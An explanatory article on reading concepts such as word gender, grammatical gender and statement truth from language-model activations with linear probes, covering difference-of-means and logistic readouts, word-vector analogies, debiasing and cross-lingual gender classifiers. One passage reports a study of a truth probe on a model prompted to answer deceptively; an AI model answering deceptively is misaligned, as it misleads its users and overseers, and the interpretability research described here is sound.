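# Reading Word Gender and Simple Facts from a Language Model's Activations: The Evidence for Linear Readouts

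## What it means to read a concept from activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The usual way to find out what it has learned about the word *queen*, or about the statement that Paris is in France, is to ask it a question and read the reply. Since about 2015, researchers have also tried to find out without asking. They record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and then fit a simple formula that turns those numbers into an answer, such as feminine or masculine, or true or false. A weighted sum is often enough. It is harder to determine what we can conclude about the model when the formula works.

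### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one in a table covering its vocabulary. Systems of the early 2010s such as word2vec produced only a table of this kind. They learned one fixed list for each word, called its word vector, from the words that tend to occur around it. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, traces this approach to the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words found in similar contexts tend to share meanings. Because a word vector is fixed, *bank* has the same numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

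The transformer, the design behind today's language models, starts from such a table and keeps revising. It is a stack of layers. At every token, each layer computes a new list of numbers from what the layers below have produced, both there and at earlier tokens, and adds it to the list already in place. The list that stands at one token after one layer is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

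activation after layer ℓ = table entry + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 1.3 million of these numbers.

A short technical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, warns against inferring that concepts must lie along straight lines in this space because the layers work by adding. If someone adds a vector to the total at one layer, every later layer computes its contribution from the altered input using nonlinear functions, so the final total does not simply shift by the same vector. The architecture therefore does not guarantee that weighted sums will detect any concept. Evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models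 represent concepts as directions, has to come from experiments.

### A weighted sum and a threshold

Write *x* for an activation, a list of *d* numbers. A linear readout multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

For a yes-or-no question, the answer is yes when the score is above zero. For a quantity, such as a year, the score itself is the answer. The weights form a list as long as the activation, so they can be pictured as an arrow in the same space, which is why people call them a direction. The score rises as the activation lies further along the arrow. Points that score zero form a flat boundary at right angles to the arrow, with one class on each side.

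A probe is a readout fitted to labelled examples while the model itself stays unchanged. To build one for gender, a researcher runs several hundred words with lexical gender through the model, stores the activations, and labels each one feminine or masculine. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning; Stańczak's examples include *father* and *waitress*. Grammatical gender is different and needs its own labels. The German noun *Storch* (stork), for example, is masculine whatever the sex of the bird.

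The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers. Language researchers were already using a similar method. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the first studies to 2015, when Köhn (2015) and Gupta et al. (2015) trained classifiers on word vectors. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany et al., 2016) then used classifiers to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from the single vector an encoder produced for it.

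### Finding the weights

Logistic regression is the most common method. It converts the score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts *w* and *b* step by step until the labels of the training examples are as probable as possible. Examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the weights most, while those far out on the correct side have little effect.

Difference of means needs no adjusting at all. Average the activations of the feminine words, average those of the masculine words, and subtract:

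w = μ_F − μ_M

The last part of the readout is a constant that puts the zero point halfway between the two class averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this direction depends only on the class averages, whereas logistic regression uses every training example and can find a direction that separates the classes better.

What the plain difference leaves out is scatter. Some of the numbers in an activation may vary a great deal among words of the same gender, for reasons that have nothing to do with gender, and a sensible classifier would trust those numbers less. The usual correction is

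w = Σ⁻¹(μ_F − μ_M)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each number varies within a class and how far pairs of numbers rise and fall together. Multiplying by its inverse lowers the weight on the noisy numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, who used both versions to study true and false statements, note that the corrected one is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936.

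A small example shows how much the two readouts can differ. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Feminine words average (1, 3) and masculine words average (−1, −3). Within each gender, the first number has a variance of 0.1, the second has a variance of 9, and the two are uncorrelated. The plain difference between the averages is (2, 6). The correction divides each entry by its variance, which gives about (20, 0.67). The midpoint of the averages is (0, 0), so *b* is zero for both readouts. Now suppose a new word has the activation (0.9, −2).

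| Readout | Weights | Score of the new word | Answer | Correct on further words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 6) | 1.8 − 12 = −10.2 | masculine | about 87% |
| Corrected difference | (20, 0.67) | 18 − 1.3 ≈ +16.7 | feminine | about 99.95% |

(The last column assumes that the scatter follows a bell curve.)

The readouts give different answers because they weight the second number differently. The averages are 6 apart on that number and only 2 apart on the first, so the plain difference gives the second number three times the weight. But the second number is noisy. Its standard deviation is 3, so its averages are only two standard deviations apart, compared with more than six for the first number. The word's value of −2 on the second number is unremarkable for either gender, while its value of 0.9 on the first is typical of feminine words and six standard deviations from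 the masculine average, so the corrected readout's answer of feminine is right.

The plain difference, (2, 6), is still the better direction for moving from one class average to the other. Adding it to the masculine average, (−1, −3), gives the feminine average, (1, 3), but adding a multiple of the corrected weights, (20, 0.67), never does. This is essentially why Marks and Tegmark distinguish between the two. The corrected weights give a good boundary between the classes, and the plain difference is their candidate for the direction along which the model represents the concept.

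Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the corrected direction if both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. The proof rescales the space until the scatter is equal in all directions. The best direction then runs straight from one class average to the other, and undoing the rescaling introduces the factor Σ⁻¹.

Real data make these directions harder to estimate. The covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has over eight million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than numbers it has no inverse unless one adds a stabilising term. When a flat boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, logistic regression drifts towards the boundary with the widest margin, which may be tilted away from the concept's direction to reduce the influence of some other feature that happens to vary in the data. Difference of means is less flexible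 and so less prone to such errors. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions fitted to separate halves of the data and found that differences of means agreed with each other better than logistic weights did in all 23 cases it could compare, with the gap clearly above zero in 17.

### Scoring a readout

A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on fewer than 4,096 examples, can nearly always reproduce its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its score on the training examples is therefore worthless as evidence. Held-out testing avoids this problem by fitting the weights on one part of the data and scoring them on the rest. Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes on a random 80 per cent of each dataset and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent.

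Cross-validation does this in rotation, so that every example is used once as a test. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used five rotations at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to read the gender of the name signed on a message. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, peaked at 0.717. The same procedure recovered the dialect of the text with an accuracy of 0.988, so the method probably does not explain the modest accuracy for names.

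Accuracy depends on the threshold. If a readout ranks every feminine word above every masculine one but its constant is wrong, it may label all of them feminine and get half of them wrong. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. In the two-number example, the plain difference is right on 87 per cent of words and has an AUROC of about 0.94.

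An AUROC near 0 means that the readout separates the classes almost perfectly but has them the wrong way round. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe to plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 onwards it sorted new statements of that type almost without error. On statements containing the word *not*, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, a failure that tests on plain statements alone would not have revealed.

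### Which layer, which token

The reversal went away in the middle layers, where the probe for plain statements also worked on negated ones. Earlier studies often fixed one layer in advance, which can miss such results. Poulis and colleagues found that simple facts about cities became readable early in the network and the correctness of arithmetic only much later, so no single layer was best for everything. Trying all the layers carries a smaller risk, because the best of 32 scores will be partly luck. Researchers can avoid this by picking the layer on one set of held-out data and reporting the score on another. The selection rule also matters. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, moving one cut-off between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer qualified, or whether any did, in 8 of 24 cases.

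A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so only the last token can draw on the whole sentence. Most studies of statements read the activation there. Marks and Tegmark tested this choice with an experiment called patching. They ran a model on a prompt ending in a true statement about Toronto and stored its activations. Then they ran it on the matching false statement about Chicago, swapped in the stored activations one position and one layer at a time, and checked whether the model moved towards answering "TRUE". The swaps that mattered were at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the position of the answer. They chose the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that all the statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

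Reading activations one token later can change the result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fitted logistic and difference-of-means probes to four models' activations on medical questions. At the last token of the question, the two probes had similar AUROC, except on questions written in a note-like style, where difference of means scored 0.07 higher on average. At the first token of the answer, both probes did worse, and the gap on note-style questions grew to 0.118.

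### Three claims to keep apart

If a probe for gender does well on held-out words, three claims might follow, each needing more evidence than the one before. The first is that one can decode gender from the activations, the second is that the model stores gender along a direction, and the third is that the model uses this direction when it produces text.

Decoding is the least demanding sense of reading a concept. It means that a readout recovers the concept on examples not used to fit it, and does so better than a classifier that sees only the text. Many things pass this test by accident. Adi and colleagues represented sentences by averaging their word vectors, a method not designed to record length. A classifier still put sentences into the right one of eight length bands 45 to 65 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for always guessing the most common band. The main reason seems to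 be that an average of more vectors tends to lie closer to zero.

Whether a weighted sum can decode a concept depends on the form of the information as well as its presence. Later layers of an image network cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself. Yet when Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to the layers of ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error in classifying pictures fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw data for the same lion. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could not read it quickly enough to escape the lion. So when a linear probe fails, the activations may still contain the concept in a form that a weighted sum cannot decode.

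If the model stores a concept along a direction, that same direction should separate the classes for new words, topics and sentence forms. The probe whose predictions reversed on negated statements had no such direction in its early layers. A high score does little to identify the direction, since the two directions in the worked example are about 70 degrees apart and both comfortably beat guessing. Some concepts also need more than one direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) allows up to C − 1 directions for a concept with C classes, so a language with three grammatical genders would need two.

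According to Belinkov, early probing work mostly took for granted that the model uses the direction a probe finds. But a probe is fitted after the model has been trained, and the model may not compute with what the probe picks up. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation while the model runs, by pushing it along the direction or removing the direction altogether, and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark pushed activations of false statements towards "true" and measured the effect on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 makes the model as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. With probes fitted to statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish words, the logistic direction reached 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and the difference of means reached 0.77, even though the two kinds of probe had classified the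 Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58, so the advantage of the difference of means may depend on the model.

Later experiments have found the same separation between reading and use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured both for relations between a word and its broader category. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B model, a linear method often recovered the relation reasonably well, but editing the activation along the directions it found only weakly changed the words the model predicted. Two smaller Llama models did fairly well on both measures.

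Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed one truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a limited number of features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. When they built the rankings on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per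 cent, so the features that ranked high only for the probe still had some effect on the answers.

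## Masculine and feminine words in word vectors and names

The best-known example of a concept that lies along a direction is that the word vector for *king*, minus the vector for *man*, plus the vector for *woman*, is close to the vector for *queen*. The example comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013), which predates the transformer. Gender is easier to study in word vectors than in activations because each word has only one vector, and some methods that researchers now use on large models began with word vectors.

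### The vector offset

Mikolov and colleagues took their vectors from the input table of a recurrent network, a language model that reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. They trained it on 320 million words of broadcast news, with no information about grammar or meaning beyond the text itself. Their method treats the relation between two words as the difference between their vectors, called the offset. Suppose *a* is to *b* as *c* is to some unknown word, and every vector has length 1. Compute

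y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and answer with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with *y*. The cosine depends on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the famous example *a* is *man*, *b* is *king* and *c* is *woman*.

The main test had 8,000 grammar questions, such as "*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?", on the forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs. The largest vectors, with 1,600 numbers each, gave the right word 39.6 per cent of the time (62.2 per cent for verbs, 29.2 for nouns and 23.9 for adjectives). That was a strong result, since guessing succeeds in a small fraction of one per cent of cases and an older method, latent semantic analysis, reached at most 16.5 per cent with the same training text. But none of the questions was about gender. The paper uses "king − man + woman" as an illustration and gives no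 score for gender pairs.

### The words that the search leaves out

For vectors of length 1, choosing the highest cosine with *y* means choosing the word *w* with the highest value of

cos(w, king) − cos(w, man) + cos(w, woman)

The answer should therefore resemble *king* and *woman* but not *man*. However, *king* has a cosine of 1 with itself, which can give it the highest score. For example, if *king* has a cosine of 0.23 with *man* and 0.13 with *woman*, it scores 1 − 0.23 + 0.13 = 0.90. If *queen* has a cosine of 0.65 with *king*, 0.17 with *man* and 0.32 with *woman*, it scores 0.65 − 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.80, so the answer is *king*. The usual programs avoid this by excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers.

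Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the search without that rule, on a later question set in which 506 of 19,544 questions are about gender. In 93 per cent of cases the nearest word was the one that had received the offset, which would be *king* in the question "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" In another 5 per cent it was the second word of the question, *woman* in this example. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran the same question set on the widely used Google News vectors. Accuracy fell from 74 to 21 per cent when they let the program return the input words.

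The rule matters most for examples about stereotypes. The standard program completes "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to" with *homemaker*, but without the rule it returns *computer programmer*. Likewise, it completes "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to" with *nurse* under the rule and *doctor* without it. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, but they object to this way of showing it, because returning *nurse* is weak evidence of bias when the program cannot return *doctor*.

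Excluding the input words as possible answers also makes some questions easy to answer without the offset. Linzen ignored the first two words and returned the nearest neighbour of the third. This was right for 70 per cent of plurals, because *bananas* is close to *banana*. Across all categories it was right about 24 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the full method, so the offset did help considerably.

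A better test compares the offsets directly. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) checks whether the offsets of correctly matched pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, are more parallel than those of shuffled pairs, such as France–Beijing. On this scale, 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. The Google News vectors scored 0.85 for inflections such as plurals, but only 0.56 for encyclopedic relations such as capitals and 0.54 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms. In the encyclopedic group, the shuffled offsets were nearly as parallel as the correct ones (an average cosine of 0.17 against 0.20), probably because countries sit in one region of the space and capitals in another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction.

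That weaker regularity doesn't help in finding the capital of France, but it is enough for a gender readout, which only has to classify a word as masculine or feminine, not find its partner. The average offset from the masculine to the feminine word over all pairs is the difference of means, μ_F − μ_M, regardless of how the words are paired.

### Ten pairs and one direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, built such a readout from the Google News vectors, which have 300 numbers each. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries, kept the 26,377 with fewer than 20 characters and no capitals, digits or punctuation, and scaled those vectors to length 1.

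The researchers chose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender and first tested each pair alone. Crowd workers in the United States suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that carry a gender stereotype, such as *sewing* or *football*. The researchers kept the 50 most frequent feminine and the 50 most frequent masculine suggestions from each list. The she–he readout classified a word as feminine if its vector was closer to *she* than to *he*. When the vectors have length 1, this is a linear readout with weights x_she − x_he and a threshold of zero.

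| Pair | Correct on words gendered by definition | Correct on stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |

A single pair of words, without any fitting, matches the crowd's judgment about nine times in ten. Each list has only 100 words, so a gap like the seven points for woman–man could easily be chance. The twelve-point gap for Mary–John is harder to attribute to chance, and it runs the other way, with the two names sorting stereotyped words better than words like *waitress*.

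The ten differences are not parallel. *Man* can also be a verb or refer to humanity, the words in a pair can have different associations apart from gender, and word counts in any finite text are noisy. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined the pairs with principal component analysis. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the ten difference vectors, the first principal component is the arrow *u* of length 1 that makes

(d₁·u)² + (d₂·u)² + … + (d₁₀·u)²

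as large as possible. The second does the same among arrows at right angles to the first, and so on. One component accounted for most of the variation. For ten random vectors the shares decline gradually, with no such leader, so Bolukbasi and colleagues took the first component, *g*, as the gender direction.

Recent work supports a dominant component but suggests that it captures less of the variation than earlier work indicated. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) repeated the analysis with word2vec and two other systems for learning word vectors, GloVe and FastText. It found that the first component accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation among gender pairs, and the first five together for nearly 80 per cent.

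### Meaning and stereotype on one scale

A gender direction gives a score to neutral words such as *nurse* as well as to words such as *queen* that are feminine by definition. To find out what the scores of neutral words reflect, Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations by their position along she–he. The most feminine were *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and the most masculine were *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation had a feminine stereotype, a masculine one or neither, and their ratings correlated moderately with the vectors (rank correlation 0.51). The ranking was much the same in GloVe vectors built from web pages (rank correlation 0.81), so it was not specific to the original vectors, which were trained on Google News.

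The researchers also searched the whole vocabulary for pairs of similar words whose vectors differ in the same direction as those of *she* and *he*. They found the same mixture, including *queen*–*king* and *sister*–*brother* but also *nurse*–*surgeon* and *sewing*–*carpentry*. At least five of the ten judges called 72 of the 150 highest-scoring pairs appropriate, and at least five called 29 stereotyped.

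A high score on this readout therefore shows which gender a word leans towards, but not that the word has lexical gender. A second direction in the vectors indicates, less reliably, whether the lean is part of the word's meaning. To find it, Bolukbasi and colleagues compiled 218 words that are gendered by definition and fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin, to separate them from the other words. It was right about 95 per cent of the time when both classes counted equally. But words gendered by definition are so rare in the vocabulary of 26,377 that the classifier's F-score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was only 0.63.

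### Gender without the gender direction

If *g* held all the gender in a neutral word such as *nurse*, it would be easy to take out. The method that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed subtracts the part of the vector that lies along *g*,

w′ = w − (w·g)g

and rescales the result to length 1. It also adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that every neutral word is equally far from both. Afterwards *nurse* scores exactly zero on the gender direction. When the researchers repeated the search for she–he pairs, the share that a majority of judges found stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 per cent.

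Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender information remains after this removal. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest by their scores in the original vectors. They then divided the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine words into two groups using k-means clustering, which places each vector in the group with the nearest average and uses no labels. The groups matched the labels for 99.9 per cent of the words with the original vectors and 92.5 per cent with the altered ones. Two-group k-means always divides the space with a flat boundary halfway between the two averages, so even after the removal, a linear readout with different weights recovered the old labels very well.

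They also trained a classifier with a curved boundary on 1,000 words and tested whether it generalised to 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.25 per cent with the original vectors and 88.88 per cent with the altered ones. A rival method trains new vectors so that most of the gender information ends up in one number, which users can then drop. This method hid the information less well, with the classifier still reaching 96.53 per cent.

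The reason is that the words keep their neighbours. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Removing the *g* component from two word vectors lowers their dot product, which measures their similarity, by (w·g)(v·g). Bolukbasi and colleagues found that occupations have an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with *g*, so the similarity of two typical occupations falls by only 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.006, on a scale that runs up to 1. In Gonen and Goldberg's data, the share of a word's neighbours that were originally masculine correlated with the word's original score at 0.74 before the removal and 0.69 after it.

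The classifiers' labels came from the original gender direction, and the experiments used only words with extreme scores. Among the most masculine were *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*, and among the most feminine were *bra*, *petite* and *breastfeeding*. A classifier could do well on such words by learning to recognise sport, clothing and motherhood. This weakens the experiments as evidence of where a network represents gender itself, but it largely supports Gonen and Goldberg's argument, because a program that screens job applications could discriminate through these same associations. They conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

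Kresin and colleagues confirm the pattern. Removing the first component brought the average score of neutral words on the gender direction almost to zero in all three sets of vectors. They also used an association test that compares how close two groups of words, such as two sets of occupations, are to masculine and feminine words. Its result did not depend strongly on any single component and changed slowly and unevenly as they removed more components. Each further removal also disturbed the vectors more.

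### First names in large language models

A transformer produces a different activation for a word in every sentence, so the method needs an average activation for each word. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied it to four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used nine of the ten original pairs, leaving out Mary–John because they planned to test the direction on names. For each word, they collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences, made a second version of each with the genders swapped, and averaged the word's activations. The first principal component of the nine pair differences explained 32 to 42 per cent of the variation, compared with about 18 per cent for random word pairs in Llama-3.1-8B.

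The researchers next placed each of 470 first names in the same 240 sentences and averaged its activations too. They labeled a name female if more than half of the people with that name in US Social Security records are female. They then fit three logistic regressions to predict these labels. The first used the whole averaged activation, the second used only a single number, the name's position along the gender direction, and the third used only its position along a random direction.

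| Model | Whole activation | Gender direction only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

This is good evidence that the direction carries over to new material. It came from words like *mother* and *himself*, yet in three of the four models it sorted unseen names about as well as, or better than, a classifier fitted to names. This is probably partly because some 330 training names are too few to estimate the classifier's thousands of weights well. The sample deliberately included ambiguous names, and the label flips at 50 per cent, which helps explain why accuracy was only around 75 per cent.

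The models' answers followed the records more closely than positions along the gender direction did. When An and colleagues asked Llama whether the bearer of each name was male or female, the probability it gave to "female" correlated at 0.87 with the share of women in the records, after they had spread the shares evenly over ten bands. The correlation for the position along the gender direction was 0.65. For Mistral, the figures were 0.91 and 0.40. Evidently, these models can produce gender information about names that this one direction does not capture.

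Context also changes the score. An and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" and compared the activations at the two occurrences of the name. The first comes before the occupation, so its activation cannot reflect the occupation. At the second, the name had moved towards the feminine side after occupations held mostly by women, and towards the masculine side after those held mostly by men. Ambiguous names moved the most. The mixture of meaning and stereotype in word vectors persists in transformers, where the stereotype of *nurse* can also spread to a person's name.

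Sometimes the context is too weak to change the score. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch version of BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions, and saved copies during training. Gender became clearly readable with a linear support vector machine after about 20 passes through the training text. They then took sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber") and read the activation of the occupation, which often stayed on the masculine side despite the pronoun. This is compatible with An and colleagues' result, since they read the activation of the name instead. The Dutch finding also comes from a single model. Still, both results are reasons not to treat the score as the gender the model assigns to the person in the sentence.

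An and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts a model's behaviour. The models read biographies with the name replaced and had to guess the occupation. Llama recognised dietitians more often when they had feminine names, and pastors more often when they had masculine ones. For each of 28 occupations, the researchers measured how strongly the name's gender affected the share of correct guesses, and how strongly the name's position along the gender direction was associated with the probability of the right occupation. Across occupations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral, but they differed widely for some occupations. In Llama, the effect was strong for nurses (0.66), but the association was weak (0.12). For professors, there was almost no effect (0.04), but the association was substantial (−0.50). A correlation of this kind cannot establish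 that the model uses the direction.

### Averaging over tokens

Compared with these results, the peak accuracy of 0.717 for name gender in *It's How You Ask* looks surprisingly low. The researchers added "Sign off as" and a name to requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They used the most common men's and women's names from the 1990 US census, which should be much easier to classify than the ambiguous names in An and colleagues' sample. The probe's accuracy peaked at layer 5 of the Llama model and was mostly between 0.61 and 0.68 in later layers.

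One likely reason is that the probe was given the average activation over all the tokens in the prompt, rather than the activation at the name. Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens and only the name's activation depends on the name's gender. Averaging then divides the difference between masculine and feminine names by 50, but it divides the random variation only by the square root of 50, or about 7, if the tokens vary independently. So if the two genders are 3 standard deviations apart at the name, they are only about 0.42 apart in the average, and the accuracy of a readout along the direction that separates them falls from 93 to 58 per cent.

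The position of the name probably makes this worse. The name came at the end of the request, so hardly any other token could carry information about it. By contrast, the same method read the dialect of the prompt almost perfectly. For dialect, the probe had to distinguish requests with more hedges, tag questions and words like *we* from more direct ones, and averaging captures those features because they are spread over the whole text.

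An and colleagues also averaged activations, but only those at the name, over many sentences. This keeps the information about the name and cancels much of what varies with the sentence, whereas averaging a name with the words around it does the opposite.

*Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) raises the same concern about models that process speech, where earlier studies often averaged over the whole recording before fitting a probe for the speaker's gender. It instead uses a probe that learns how much weight to give each position, so a few informative positions can count for more than the rest.

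Another possible explanation for the low score is that the model represents the gender of a sign-off name only weakly. *It's How You Ask* favours this explanation, noting that changing the name had virtually no effect on the replies. But its probing procedure can apparently miss information that is plainly in the text. At layer 0, before the model has combined any tokens, even the probe for dialect was at chance, although the two versions of each request contain different words. An average of the table entries for those words should distinguish the versions, just as the sentence averages of Adi and colleagues revealed sentence length. A probe at the name's own token would show whether the procedure also missed the gender of the names.

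## The grammatical gender of nouns

The word for "key" is masculine in German (*Schlüssel*) and feminine in Spanish (*llave*), while the word for "bridge" is feminine in German (*Brücke*) and masculine in Spanish (*puente*). Keys and bridges have no sex, so gender here is a property of the noun. It determines the form of the words around the noun. In Spanish, "the pretty key" is *la llave bonita*, with a feminine article and a feminine adjective ending. Linguists call this matching "agreement".

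Nouns like these are a better test of what a vector contains than *queen*, whose gender can be inferred from its meaning. The meaning of *llave* is almost no help in predicting its gender, since the German word for the same object is masculine. If a readout correctly predicts the gender of *llave*, the information probably came from the grammar of the surrounding text, and researchers can check this by changing the grammar and training new vectors. Dictionaries also label the gender of tens of thousands of nouns, whereas few English words are gendered by definition.

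A noun's gender is somewhat related to its meaning, though. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) found a significant correlation between the two for inanimate nouns in 18 languages, so meaning may help a readout predict gender a little.

### Swedish nouns

Swedish nouns have two genders, common (also called uter) and neuter. Common nouns take the article *en*, as in *en häst* (a horse), and neuter nouns take *ett*, as in *ett äpple* (an apple). The common gender arose when the old masculine and feminine merged. Basirat and Tang (2018) proposed predicting a noun's gender from its word vector, and Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat (2020), in *Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender*, followed their approach with a detailed study of the errors.

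Researchers built word vectors of 50 numbers from Swedish Wikipedia and web news, and took the genders of 21,162 fairly frequent nouns from a dictionary. About 71 per cent of the nouns are uter, so a useful classifier has to beat 71 per cent. Their classifier, a small neural network, was right on 92.0 per cent of 2,143 held-out nouns. Because it was a neural network, its success can show that the vectors contain information about gender, but not that gender lies along a direction.

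The vectors came from counts of the words that occur near each noun. On a separate set of nouns, the researchers varied which neighbours they counted:

| Neighbours counted | One word | Two words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the noun | 93.5% | 88.4% | 78.6% |
| After the noun | 70.9% | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| On both sides | 91.7% | 83.7% | 74.5% |

The single word before the noun, often an article or an adjective, is enough to predict the noun's gender. The word after the noun is useless for this, since the network using it classified nearly every noun as uter and identified only 2 per cent of the neuter nouns. Counting more words makes the result worse, probably because some of them are articles that belong to other nouns.

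The errors fit this explanation. On the final test, the network correctly classified 95 per cent of uter nouns but only 84 per cent of neuter ones. Of its 171 mistakes, 44 were on nouns that usually appear without an agreeing article or adjective. *Pistolhot*, for example, occurs mostly in the phrase *under pistolhot* ("at gunpoint"), and the network assigned it the more common gender. Another 110 mistakes were on forms with several uses. *Vad* can mean "what", "calf" (uter) or "bet" (neuter), and a single vector represents all three. The remaining 17 came from noise in the data, such as nouns whose gender in the text differs from that in the dictionary.

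Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat also suggest that meaning plays a role, because uter and neuter nouns form separate clusters in a plot of the vectors. This is weak evidence, since grammatical agreement alone would produce such clusters, especially in vectors that record only the preceding word.

### Danish, Dutch and vectors that depend on context

If word vectors encode gender similarly across languages, a classifier trained on one language should work on another. Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, tested this with Swedish, Danish and Dutch, which all distinguish uter from neuter. They used a collection of 300-dimensional word vectors aligned across languages, so that words with similar meanings lie close together whatever their language.

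| Trained on | Tested on Swedish | Tested on Danish | Tested on Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 93.6% | 73.9% | 73.4% |
| Danish | 81.2% | 91.8% | 78.5% |
| Dutch | 71.3% | 78.5% | 93.3% |
| Always answering "uter" | 74% | 68% | 75% |

Veeman and Basirat use too lenient a baseline when they conclude that all six transfers worked to some degree. They compare each score with random guessing in the proportions of the two languages, which is right only 59 to 62 per cent of the time. A classifier that answered "uter" for every Dutch noun would beat their baseline for Swedish and Dutch by 13 points without using any information about the nouns. Measured against the last row of the table, the transfers between Swedish and Dutch fail in both directions, while the four involving Danish succeed by 3.5 to 10.5 points.

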